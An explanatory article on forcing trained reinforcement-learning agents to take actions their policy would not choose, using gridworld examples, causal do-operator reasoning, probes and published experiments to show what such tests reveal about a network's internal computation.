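# Forcing trained agents to take actions their policy would not choose, as a test of what the network computes

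## What does it mean for an agent to take a non-policy action?

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, and engineers trained that network by adjusting its numerical weights until its actions earned high reward or matched recorded examples. A non-policy action is one that the trained agent's policy would rarely or never choose in its current situation. A tester who wants to study such an action therefore usually has to force it, by executing it in place of the action the network selected.

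Researchers force an agent to take actions its policy would not choose to find out what its network computes. The network's weights are hard to interpret, and its ordinary behaviour often fits several explanations. An agent that follows the same route through a maze every time may be tracking its position or repeating a fixed sequence of turns. One way to tell which is to force it off the route and watch its next moves.

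### A small gridworld

In a hypothetical maze of five columns and five rows, enclosed by a wall, an agent starts in the bottom-left square and can move up, down, left or right, one square at a time. A reward lies on the middle square, in column 3 of row 3, which is unmarked. At each step the agent observes only which of the four neighbouring squares are wall. The trained agent nearly always moves right twice, then up twice.

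The state of this world is the agent's true square. The observation is the list of neighbouring walls, which contains less information than the state. In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) define an observation as a lossy function of the state. Columns 2, 3 and 4 of the bottom row all produce the same observation, a wall below and floor on the other sides, so the observation alone is not enough to determine when to turn upwards. The network has to carry information from step to step, such as a count of its moves, and the activations that carry it are the network's hidden state.

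A trajectory is the record of one run. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents it as a time-ordered sequence of states, actions and rewards. In the gridworld, the usual trajectory has four moves and a reward at the end.

Definitions of a policy differ slightly. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, while Schlegel and colleagues define it as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each action. In the gridworld, the policy needs the history because the current observation is ambiguous. Suppose that after two moves to the right, the policy gives "up" a probability of 97%, "right" 3%, and "left" and "down" 0%.

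### The perception-action loop

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, wrote out the cycle between an agent and its world as four dependencies:

$$w_t \sim P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad o_t \sim P(o_t \mid w_t)$$

$$m_t \sim P(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid m_t)$$

The sign ~ means "drawn from this probability distribution". The state of the world *w* depends on the previous state and the previous action, and the observation *o* depends on the current state. The agent's memory *m*, which in a recurrent network is the hidden state, depends on the previous memory and the new observation. The action *a* depends on the memory.

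A forced action breaks this loop between the network's choice and the world. In a causal diagram in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the agent's decision influences the next state only through a separate variable, the action that actually takes place, which a human may override. The agent decides before the override, and its decision cannot depend on the override's outcome. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the *virtual policy*, the rule the agent computes, from the *empirical policy*, which describes what happens in the environment. They write the empirical policy as $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The two policies are the same when no action is modified. When a tester forces a move to the right at column 3, the virtual policy still gives "up" a probability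 of 97%, but the empirical policy gives "right" a probability of 100%.

Setting a variable from outside is an intervention. It removes the variable's usual causes (written with the *do*-operator in causal theory) and, as Langlois and Everitt point out, affects only what is downstream. Forcing "right" changes the agent's next square and everything that follows from it, but not the hidden state from which the network had already selected "up".

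A tester can also intervene on the agent's memory instead of its action. This kind of experiment starts with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which score each possible answer with its own learned weighted sum of the activations and return the answer with the highest score. In the gridworld, a researcher could record the hidden state and the agent's true column on many steps, then train a probe to predict the column from the hidden state.

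High probe accuracy would show that the information is present but not that the network uses it, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) stress in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. To test for use, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's answer changes and check whether behaviour changes to match. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) made such edits along the direction a probe had found and compared them with edits of the same size in a random direction.

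Allchin also noticed a problem with training probes only on the agent's own runs. A good score may then mean that the network tracks the state, or only that the agent visits a small set of states. In the gridworld, an agent on its usual route is in column 3 after exactly two moves, so a probe for the column might be reading a step counter. Allchin therefore trained further probes on random play, where the agent's habits no longer restrict which states occur.

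### Four manipulations

Researchers use several methods to put an agent where its policy would not have taken it, and often discuss these methods together. The four in the table all start at the same moment, with the agent in column 3 of the bottom row, about to move up.

| Manipulation | What the tester does in the gridworld | Where the agent is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely but permitted action | Forces "right", which has a probability of 3% | Column 4 |
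| Action the policy never takes | Forces "left", which has a probability of zero | Column 2 |
| Action outside the trained set | Imposes a pause, for which the network has no output | Column 3 |
| Moving the agent directly | Places the agent on a new square without any move | Any square the tester likes |

If a policy gives an action a small but nonzero probability, the agent would eventually take it without intervention. Forcing the action lets the tester observe it without waiting and choose when it happens. The agent probably encountered similar situations in training, even if only occasionally.

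"Never" is harder to define. The networks that Déletang and colleagues trained end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and gives every action a nonzero probability. For such an agent, "never" means "too rarely to matter". The word is literal when an agent acts greedily, meaning that it always takes its top-scoring action. Even then, the action may have been common in training. In their control tasks, Schlegel and colleagues had their agents pick a random action with probability 0.1 so that they would explore. If someone later ran such an agent greedily, it would never take some of the actions it had taken in training.

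Choosing actions at random is convenient, but it does not guarantee non-policy actions. Witty and colleagues let agents play Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, for a set number of steps, executed 10 or 20 random actions, and then returned control to the agent. Amidar has five movement actions, so a uniform random draw from them would match the agent's own choice about one time in five if the agent always chooses one of those five. The paper advises readers to think critically about whether their method departs from the agent's policy.

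A pause is a different case. Taufeeque and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has four moves and no way to stand still, so the team gave it what they call thinking steps. In each one, the network runs and outputs a move, the experimenters discard the move, and the network receives the same board again. Only the hidden state changes. Whether a pause is foreign to the policy depends on the training. In a separate experiment, the team added an explicit "do nothing" action to the game and trained the agent with it, which made pausing an ordinary choice.

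When a tester moves the agent directly, the tester changes the state of the world and the agent takes no action. Witty and colleagues did this when they started the Amidar player on a randomly chosen tile, and Déletang and colleagues did it when they pushed an agent across the corridor of a T-shaped maze. Direct placement can put an agent in situations that no sequence of moves would produce. Even when it puts the agent on a familiar square, the history differs. For example, forcing "right" and placing the agent in column 4 leave the world in the same state, but the agent moved right only in the first case.

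Forcing an agent to take a non-policy action is different from off-policy learning. As the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* explain, off-policy learning involves a target policy, which the algorithm learns about, and a behaviour policy, which selects the actions. According to the slides of *Lecture 20*, from a course at McGill University, the target policy is typically greedy and the behaviour policy exploratory, and the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take, a condition called coverage. The algorithm uses the resulting data to adjust a policy or an estimate of its value. A forced-action test leaves the weights unchanged, and a tester can apply it to any trained agent, regardless of the training method.

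The terms are still easy to confuse, because Witty and colleagues call their random test moves "off-policy actions". The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning also predicts less about overridden actions than one might expect. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a supervisor modifies *during* training. They found that off-policy Q-learning ignores the modifications, and that one on-policy method ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning while other on-policy methods do not.

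### Where a forced action leaves a trace

After the tester forces "right" in column 3, the change can reach the network's later computation along several paths.

The forced action has changed the environment, since the agent is now in column 4. The agent can undo this in the gridworld by moving one step left. The effect of a forced action in Sokoban may be permanent, because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

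The next observation may or may not reveal the change. A successful move up would have brought the agent to a square with no walls around it. The agent instead observes "wall below", which rules out that move but fits columns 2, 3 and 4.

Some networks also receive a record of past actions as part of their input. If the record contains "right", the ambiguity disappears.

Finally, the hidden state carries over from before the intervention. The network selected "up" from this state, and anything it had stored in preparation for that move is still there when the next observation arrives.

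The number of these paths depends on the architecture. A network without memory computes its action from the current observation alone, so a forced move can affect it only by changing what it observes later. For such a network, forcing "right" and lifting the agent into column 4 are the same experiment. (It could not have learned the example route reliably, since it would respond identically in columns 2, 3 and 4.) Many networks without a hidden state still receive a few recent observations along with the current one. The Amidar agents of Witty and colleagues received the current game frame and the previous three, so the visible effect of a forced move stayed in their input for a few steps and then dropped out.

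A recurrent network updates its hidden state at every step. In the simplest version that Schlegel and colleagues describe, rewritten in the symbols of the loop above, the update is

$$m_t = \sigma(W^{x}[o_t, m_{t-1}] + W^{a} a_{t-1} + b)$$

where the *W*s are matrices of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The term $W^{a} a_{t-1}$ brings in the previous action. Some designs omit it, and Schlegel and colleagues note that several earlier recurrent agents seem to have done so. The omission matters for a forced-action test. Without that term, the gridworld agent in column 4 has no way to work out which column it is in, short of walking to a side wall and counting again. If it then misses the reward, the tester has learned little about whether it can track its position, because the network never received the information it needed.

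A transformer of the kind that Chen and colleagues built has no hidden state that it updates from step to step. It computes the next action from the last *K* states and actions, together with the reward still to be collected at each point (*K* was 30 for most of their Atari games). A forced action therefore stays in the input as an explicit entry until it passes out of this window of *K* steps. The network predicts each action at the entry for the state just before it, so its activations can reflect both the action it would have chosen and the action that was taken. Language models work similarly, since each word they produce is added to the text from which they compute the next, and Déletang and colleagues count GPT-3 among the systems to which their loop applies.

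If a network takes past actions as input, the tester has to decide which action to record. In Chen and colleagues' published procedure, a single variable holds the selected action, which the program sends to the game and then appends to the transformer's input. If the tester overwrites that variable before the game receives it, the record matches the action the game carries out. If the network selects "up" and the tester changes the action inside the game, the record still contains "up". The network then receives "up" followed by "wall below", which is impossible in this gridworld because every move up from the bottom row leads away from the lower wall, even though the forced move was legal. Some training regimes, however, routinely include actions the network did not select. In Allchin's experiments, the environment chose about half of the symbols at random and the agent's input showed which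 steps it controlled, so the network encountered such actions from the start of its training.

Suppose the gridworld agent receives a correct record of the forced move and continues from column 4 with up, left, up. It reaches the reward by a route outside its usual sequence, which is hard to explain unless something in the network kept track of its position. If it instead moves up twice and stops one square to the right of the reward, it may have been following a fixed list of moves. But it may also track its position well on familiar routes and have failed here because the interruption put its hidden state into a condition that training had not prepared it for. Any test of this kind therefore raises the questions of what a non-policy action can reveal about the network's computation and what it might disturb.

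## Why can a forced action show what watching cannot?

Two different computations can select the same actions in every situation an agent brings about, in which case watching the agent cannot tell them apart. When a tester forces an action, that action no longer depends on the agent's hidden state. If the two computations would produce different behaviour or activations in the situation that follows, the agent's response is evidence for one and against the other.

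### Computations that agree on the usual route

Training tends to produce agents whose behavior fits more than one explanation of what the network computes. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, it experiences a narrower set of trajectories, and quantities that vary separately in the task start to vary together. The network can then ignore one of them without losing any reward.

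Suau and colleagues make this precise with a state representation, the subset of variables that the network keeps. A representation is Markov if it is enough to predict rewards and next states everywhere in the task, and π-Markov if it is enough to predict them in the states that the policy π visits. They prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer.

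A corridor task called Key2Door shows how a network can come to ignore a variable it observes. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a version with squares numbered 0 to 6, a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its square and whether it holds the key. It always starts on square 2, fetches the key, then turns round and walks to the door, so it holds the key whenever it is on square 3 or beyond. A network could therefore compute either "go to the door if holding the key, otherwise fetch it" or "from square 3 onwards, go to the door". The two rules select the same action at every step of every ordinary run, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching more of these runs.

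One forced move would show which rule the agent follows. Suppose a tester makes the agent step from square 2 to square 3 before it has fetched the key. An agent that checks for the key will turn back, while one that checks only its square will go on to the door and earn nothing. In Suau's version of the test, the agent starts on square 6 without the key, and an agent that relies only on its location tries to open the door.

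How often trained networks take such shortcuts depends on the training. Suau compared agents trained on two learning signals. One was the Q-value, the total reward expected after an action. The other was the advantage, which subtracts from the Q-value the average value of all the states that the network treats as the same. Agents trained on Q-values failed away from their usual trajectories, and agents trained on advantages coped. The paper's explanation is that the advantage contains the factor

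$$1 - P^{\pi}(s_t, a_t \mid \Phi(s_t))$$

where Φ is the representation. A state and action that the policy produces all the time have a high probability given Φ, so they get a small weight, and rare combinations get a larger one. Rare combinations are the ones in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Allchin found that agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the task's state, though it did happen. The environment in those experiments chose symbols at random, which probably made it harder for an agent's habits to stand in for the state.

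### The do-operator

If an observer waits for the agent to take an unlikely action unprompted, the agent may take it because its hidden state is unusual, and that state also affects what it does next.

Suppose the gridworld agent's 3% chance of moving right from column 3 arises as follows (the numbers are invented). On 980 of 1,000 visits, the network counts its moves correctly, and the agent moves right 1% of the time. On the other 20 visits, the count is off by one, and the agent always moves right, as it would in column 2. The agent then chooses "right" about 30 times, and the count is wrong in about 20 of those cases. An observer who collected these runs would mostly be studying an agent that had miscounted. If a tester instead forces "right" on visits picked at random, the count is wrong only 2% of the time.

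Causal theory marks the difference with the do-operator. The expression $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of *Y* among the cases in which *X* happened to equal *x*. The expression $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of *Y* when someone sets *X* to *x*. In the example,

$$P(\text{slipped} \mid a = \text{right}) \approx 0.67 \qquad P(\text{slipped} \mid do(a = \text{right})) = 0.02$$

Déletang and colleagues describe the operator as a substitution in a set of equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and *do* replaces one of these equations with a constant. In the perception-action loop, a forced action replaces

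$$a_t \sim P(a_t \mid m_t) \qquad \text{with} \qquad a_t = a$$

and leaves the equations for the world, the observation and the memory as they were.

One of their gridworlds shows how much watching and forcing can differ when the variable is something the agent does. An agent starts in a room with a key and a door, and a reward lies behind the door. The door may be open or closed, and the agent needs the key only when it is closed. The team trained one agent on both kinds of room. In ordinary runs, the agent got the reward with probability 0.974 when it picked up the key and 0.989 when it didn't, so the key appears to make no difference. But the agent rarely left the key behind unless the door was open. When the team controlled whether the agent picked up the key, the probability of reward was 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it.

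That comparison is about what the key does in the world. To learn about the network, a tester sets the agent's action or situation and checks whether the agent still behaves correctly. If it does, the tester works out what information the network must have been using.

### Pushing an agent off its wall

Déletang and colleagues did this with a task they call floor-memory, which tests whether an agent stores information internally or in its surroundings. The maze is T-shaped, with a wide corridor leading to a left and a right end. A cue tile at the start of the corridor shows where the reward is, with grass for the left end and sand for the right. The two cues are equally common. The agent observes only the tiles directly around it, so the cue is out of view by the time the agent has to turn.

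The team compared two agents. Agent *a* has a layer of LSTM cells, a common type of recurrent memory. Agent *b* is a convolutional network that processes the current image and carries nothing over to the next step. Both solve the task nearly every time, and both drift towards the correct side early on, walking along the left half of the corridor after grass and the right half after sand. An agent that does this no longer needs to remember the cue, because it can tell which way to turn from the nearest wall.

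To find out which agent relied on the wall, the analysts let each agent observe the cue and take three steps, then pushed the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. They ran 1,000 simulations with the push and 1,000 without. The table gives the estimated probabilities.

| Outcome | Agent *a* (memory) | Agent *b* (no memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push: on the left side midway | 0.984 | 0.991 |
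| Sand, no push: on the right side midway | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Grass, no push: finishes at the left end (correct) | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push: finishes at the right end (correct) | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right: finishes at the left end (correct) | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left: finishes at the right end (correct) | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The estimates start from a flat prior, so they are never exactly 0 or 1. A perfect record over 250 runs, for example, would give 251/252, or 0.996, so agent *a* may not have failed at all.

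The push moves the agent without using its actions, but the agent ends up where a few forced sideways moves would have left it. The two methods are interchangeable for agent *b*, which has no memory. They differ slightly for agent *a*, because forced moves would have given it an observation at each square along the way, while the push skips any squares in between.

Agent *b*'s failure can be taken as evidence of how it works because the push did not put the network in an unfamiliar situation. After a push to the right wall on a grass trial, *b* observes the kind of surroundings it meets on ordinary sand trials, which make up half of its experience. It has no memory, so it cannot detect that it was pushed.

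The success rates also fit this reading. If *b* treats a pushed grass trial as an ordinary sand trial, it should go to the right end about 97.7% of the time and succeed at a rate of 0.023. The reported rate is 0.107. In the other direction, the predicted rate is 0.010 and the reported rate is 0.004. The paper does not explain the gap between 0.023 and 0.107, but the push may sometimes leave the agent slightly off its normal line. Both reported rates are still far below the 50% that an agent choosing at random would achieve, so *b* consistently goes to the wrong end, as an agent guided by the wall should.

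Agent *a*, by contrast, was on the right side midway in at most 1.6% of ordinary grass trials, so the combination of a memory formed after grass and a right-hand wall was new or very rare for it. If *a* had failed, the result would have been ambiguous, because the unfamiliar combination might have disrupted a memory that normally works. But *a* still went to the correct end. Neither the cue nor the wall could have directed it there, which leaves the hidden state as the source of the information.

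The contents of that state are less certain. The network may have stored the cue itself or the fact that the agent had been walking on the left. Either would bring the agent back after the push, and both count as internal memory. A tester could distinguish them by forcing the agent to the wrong side from its first step, before it has walked on the correct one.

### Memory in the network and memory in the world

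Agent *b* could rely only on its surroundings, so its result confirms that the method gives the right answer in a case where the answer is known. Agents that do have access to past observations are more interesting because they could rely on either those observations or their surroundings.

Suau and colleagues tested agents like these in a similar maze, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, observes its location at every step, and gets a reward of +1 at the goal of the matching colour and −1 at the other. Each step carries a reward of −0.1, which encourages short routes. They trained the agents with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and gave the networks a stack of past observations so that the signal remained available. They then evaluated the agents in a copy of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to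 the lower one or vice versa. The resulting trajectories are also possible in the original maze, but a trained agent does not take them there.

The agents' average return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they committed to their preferred routes. They had stopped using the signal to choose their goal, since an agent that always takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one can choose from its location alone. An agent that reaches the green goal under its own policy always gets +1. If an intervention, written with the do-operator, places it at the green goal, it gets +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

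The return alone would leave some doubt, because the slip created a combination of signal and location that the late-stage agents no longer encountered. But the team also visualised the representations that PPO had learned, which omitted variables that the task requires. The result complements agent *a* by showing that a network with the means to remember something will not necessarily use them.

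Changing the agents' training experience changed the outcome. DQN, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of earlier experience, handled the ice when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its performance on the icy maze declined when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. PPO's performance also stopped declining when the experimenters replaced 20% of its actions with random ones during training. Forced actions in training can therefore prevent the habit that a forced action would later expose. They were not enough in Key2Door, where the random actions did not remove the correlation between the agent's location and the key.

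*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) formally defines external memory without using forced actions. It compares an environment with an "artifactless" copy, which lacks the features that could serve as a record. An agent of a certain capacity externalises memory if any agent of the same design, with the same capacity or less, performs worse in the copy. This definition concerns how much an environment helps a whole class of agents, whereas forcing an action tests what one trained agent relies on. The forced-action test can therefore give different results for two networks that perform equally well in the same maze.

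### Finding out which of two agents leads

A forced action can also show which of two agents influences the other. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and each takes one step left or right at the same time. One agent, the leader, picks its direction at random, and the other tries to imitate it but sometimes fails. The analyst has to work out which agent is the leader.

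Watching the two agents cannot show which one leads, however long it continues. Suppose the imitator fails to match the leader 10% of the time. Both agents then go left in 45% of runs and both go right in another 45%. In the remaining 10% they go in opposite directions, with the two possible combinations equally common. These figures are the same whichever agent leads. In the published results, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.500 after any observation.

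The analysts therefore forced the red agent to step left. If blue is the leader, its step is unaffected, and it goes left with probability 0.5. If red is the leader, blue copies the forced step with probability 0.9. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that blue leads when blue also goes left:

$$P(L{=}b \mid do(R{=}l), B{=}l) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.357$$

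If blue goes right instead:

$$P(L{=}b \mid do(R{=}l), B{=}r) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.833$$

The paper reports 0.361 and 0.823, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. It describes the imitator as "sampling a random action 10% of the time", but the 10% is probably the rate of mismatches with the leader. If the imitator acted randomly 10% of the time, half of those actions would match the leader by luck, so the mismatch rate would be 5% and the two probabilities would be 0.345 and 0.909. The reported values fit a mismatch rate of 10% much better.

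If the agents match after a single forced step, the probability that red leads rises only from 0.5 to about 0.64, because an independent blue agent would have gone left half the time anyway. A mismatch is stronger evidence that red doesn't lead, since an imitator rarely produces one. Repeating the test helps because each match multiplies the odds that red leads by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five matches in a row would raise the probability to about 95%.

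The test also depends on forcing the right variable. Overriding red's movement works only if blue responds to the step red actually takes. If blue instead copied the step red had *selected*, the override would break the match, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue was the leader.

### Intended and actual position inside the network

The same problem arises with a network's internal activations. On an ordinary step, the agent ends up on the square it chose to move to. A researcher who trains a probe to predict the agent's new square from the hidden state might conclude that the network tracks the agent's position, when the network may only hold a trace of the move it selected.

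More data from ordinary steps cannot show whether a probe detects the square the agent intended to reach or the square it reached. On those steps the two squares are the same, so labeling by either one produces identical labels and identical probes. Forcing an action makes the labels differ, because the agent reaches a square it did not intend.

Suppose a probe trained on ordinary gridworld steps correctly identifies the agent's new square 98% of the time. A researcher then forces the agent to make 300 moves that the network did not select, and applies the probe after the network processes the input following each move. The table shows invented results for three networks.

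| Square the probe names | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square reached | 276 | 15 | 96 |
| The square intended | 12 | 273 | 90 |
| Some other square | 12 | 12 | 114 |

In Network 1, the probe detects something that follows the agent's actual position. In Network 2, it detects the agent's intention instead, even though it was just as accurate on ordinary steps. The results from Network 3 support neither conclusion, partly because a forced step can change the activations in ways that stop a probe from working.

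These results describe what one probe picked up, and a network may encode both quantities. Since the labels were identical in training, the probe could have latched on to either. A better procedure includes forced steps in the training data and trains two probes, one for the square reached and one for the square intended, then tests both on forced steps held back for the purpose. Allchin provides a suitable scale, which measures how far a probe improves on always giving the most common answer:

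$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

If the most common answer is correct 20% of the time, and the two probes reach accuracies of 92% and 84%, their recoveries are 0.90 and 0.80. A network with those scores would encode both its actual position and the move its policy would have chosen. The scores would not show which one the network uses, which is why *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats interventions on the internal representation as an important check on any probe.

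The tester overrides the action only after the network has computed $m_t$, so a probe applied to $m_t$ could at best find the square the agent intended to reach, even if the network tracks its position perfectly. The earliest useful reading is of $m_{t+1}$, after a new input has given the network some evidence of what happened.

The network must also receive enough evidence to compute where the forced action left it. After a forced "right" in column 3 of the gridworld, a network can compute that it is in column 4 only if it receives a record of the executed action. If a probe finds no trace of column 4 in a network without that record, the reason is that the inputs lacked the necessary information.

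An observation can also reveal too much. If it had included the agent's coordinates, a probe could have recovered the position from the new input alone, even if the network had kept no record of it. The test is most informative when the new input and what the network already held determine the answer together, but not separately.

Researchers have already trained probes for an agent's position and its planned actions, which a forced move would separate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based grids one action at a time. They trained some probes to recover a map of the grid, including the agent's position, and others to recover its planned actions. The model encoded a coarse map. Its activations preserved more of the spatial layout and longer plans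 before it reasoned about a move, and mainly encoded the next action afterwards. The model receives the whole grid as text, so its position is in the input at every step. A forced move would therefore mainly test whether the planned actions change to suit the new square or continue the old plan. The same question applies to the plan probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their Sokoban agent.

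### Collisions and borrowed memories in blind agents

Walls sometimes create a similar separation without a tester. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step, the agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It receives the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to its starting point, and its previous action. It uses an LSTM for memory. In new houses, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time.

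When the agent selects "forward" and hits something, its actual movement differs from the intended move. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can detect a collision by comparing its previous action with the change in its position. The team trained a linear classifier to read from the hidden state whether the last action had caused a collision, and the classifier was correct on 98% of new cases. They applied it to the state *after* the agent had received its new position, as a forced-step test requires. If the hidden state had recorded only the selected action, the classifier could not have distinguished collisions from clear moves, because the action is "forward" in both cases.

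The team then narrowed the classifier to the 10 most useful of the 3,072 units in the memory, and it still scored 96%. The states of those units formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns. Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. A stricter baseline would always give the more common answer, and would score above 50% unless collisions happened on exactly half of all steps.

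They also trained decoders to predict where the agent would be a given number of steps later. Ten steps ahead, the decoders did better than a baseline that used the hidden state from an unrelated run, but further ahead they made large errors when the agent backtracked. They reason that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not enter a dead end if its memory already indicated that it would have to come back. The errors are what one would expect if the hidden state reflected the route the agent was pursuing rather than the one it would end up taking. They are weaker evidence than the collision result, though, because a decoder trained to be accurate on average will tend to miss unusual events whatever the hidden state contains.

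Another experiment used a forced path as a control. After an agent had travelled from a start point to a goal, the team copied its final memory into a second agent, which then travelled from the same start to the same goal. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% for path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. A score of 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest route.

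Some of that improvement might have come from the LSTM's structure rather than from anything it had learned. To test this, the team forced a network with random weights along the trained agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory. Because every step was forced, the two networks took the same route and differed only in their weights. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one. The trained agent's memory beat both by 13 percentage points in path efficiency and 4 points in success. These differences measure the memory's contribution more fairly than the full 22-point gap between the first agent and the second, because all three versions of the second agent faced the same task.

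The transplant started the second agent at the beginning of a journey with a memory from the end of one. This mismatch could have confused an ordinary agent, but the team had trained the second agent to start this way. The original agents had no comparable preparation for forced moves. They trained without random noise in their actions, and Wijmans and colleagues list the effects of such noise among the things they did not study.

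## When does a forced action take the network outside its training distribution?

A network is reliable only on inputs that resemble those it was trained on. Its training distribution consists of the histories it encountered in training, weighted by how often each occurred. A forced action takes the network outside this distribution when it produces a history that was very rare or absent in training. Whether it does depends on how probable the action was under the agent's policy and on what else the training included.

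### Forced actions and chance draws

Many agents select an action in two stages. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the surrounding program then draws one action at random according to those probabilities. The draw affects the network only through its next input. Suppose the program draws "up" in the gridworld, but the tester executes "right" and enters "right" in any record of past actions. The network then receives exactly the input it would have received if the program had drawn "right", so it computes the same activations.

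Forcing an action of positive probability therefore gives the network a history that the agent could have produced by chance. The tester only makes that history more common, and a short calculation shows by how much. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe how a policy generates a trajectory. The environment draws a starting state, the policy draws an action, the environment draws the next state, and so on. For an agent with memory, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of these draws:

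$$P^{\pi}(\tau) = P(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to step *t*. Now let a tester force particular actions on a set of steps *F*. On those steps the action is certain, so the factor $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ becomes 1. The environment's factors stay as they were, because the environment responds to the executed action whoever chose it. (This assumes that the tester does not use facts about the world that the agent lacks when deciding what to force.) Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels everything except the forced steps:

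$$\frac{P^{F}(\tau)}{P^{\pi}(\tau)} = \prod_{t \in F} \frac{1}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

If a tester forces three actions that each had a probability of 0.05, that history is 1/0.05³, or 8,000, times as likely as it would be under the agent's policy.

The ratio also explains why watching and forcing gave different results for the agent that sometimes miscounts. The agent moved right 1% of the time when its count was correct and 100% of the time when it was wrong. Forcing that move therefore makes histories with a correct count 100 times as common and doesn't change how common those with a wrong count are, so the share of wrong counts falls from 67% to 2%.

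If the agent fails after a forced action of this kind, the failure is a flaw in the policy itself, since the agent would occasionally fail the same way without a tester. But a rare history may have had little influence on the network's weights. Over a million training runs, a history with a probability of 1 in 8,000 would occur about 125 times. Ten forced actions with a probability of 0.05 each would produce a history that the policy generates about once in 10 trillion runs, and training would almost certainly not have included it. When the tester forces many steps in a row, a positive probability at every step therefore does little to ensure that the network was trained on the resulting history.

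The argument fails completely for an action of probability zero, because the ratio then divides by zero. If the gridworld policy gives "left" a probability of exactly zero in column 3, the agent never moves left from there in ordinary runs, so its ordinary behaviour gives no evidence of what would happen after a forced move left. The same is true of a pause imposed on a network that has no output for pausing.

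A forced action can also take the network outside its training distribution if the network makes the random draw internally and keeps a trace of it. After a chance "right", the hidden state would contain "right", but after a forced "right", it would contain whichever action the network had drawn. A mismatch between the executed action and the recorded one can cause a similar problem.

### The policy's distribution and the training distribution

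The ratio compares the test with the finished policy's behaviour, but the network learned from a wider range of behaviour. Its training included actions from many earlier policies, most of them clumsy, and may also have included exploratory actions that it no longer takes.

Suppose the gridworld agent was trained with an exploration rate of 10%, spread evenly over the four moves, and now always takes its top-scoring action. The finished policy gives "left" a probability of zero, so the ratio is undefined. With exploration, the same policy gives "left" a probability of 0.025, so forcing it makes the resulting history only 40 times as common as it would otherwise be. The network would have had many chances during training to learn what to do after moving left.

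A network may no longer handle a situation well even if it met that situation in training. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that discards the oldest entries. In the Atari experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), agents trained for 200 million steps with a buffer of 1 million, so by the end each update drew on the latest 0.5% of the agent's experience. Forgetting can follow, as in the Frozen T-Maze, where agents handled the ice early in training but lost the ability as their routes settled.

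An agent that learned by imitation can leave its training distribution even without a forced action. Its training data came from an expert, and its own small errors can take it to states that the expert never visited.

An outside evaluator often cannot find out which situations training included. Witty and colleagues raise this problem for trained agents supplied as a service, where the evaluator may have access to the environment but not to the training runs. They therefore sort states by how an agent could reach them.

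### Three sets of states

On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability above some small α when it follows its own policy from a normal start. Reachable states are those that at least one policy would encounter with probability above α. Off-policy states are the reachable states that are not on-policy. Unreachable states are all the others that the environment's rules can handle. Random pixels do not count as a state, because the game has no rule for what follows them.

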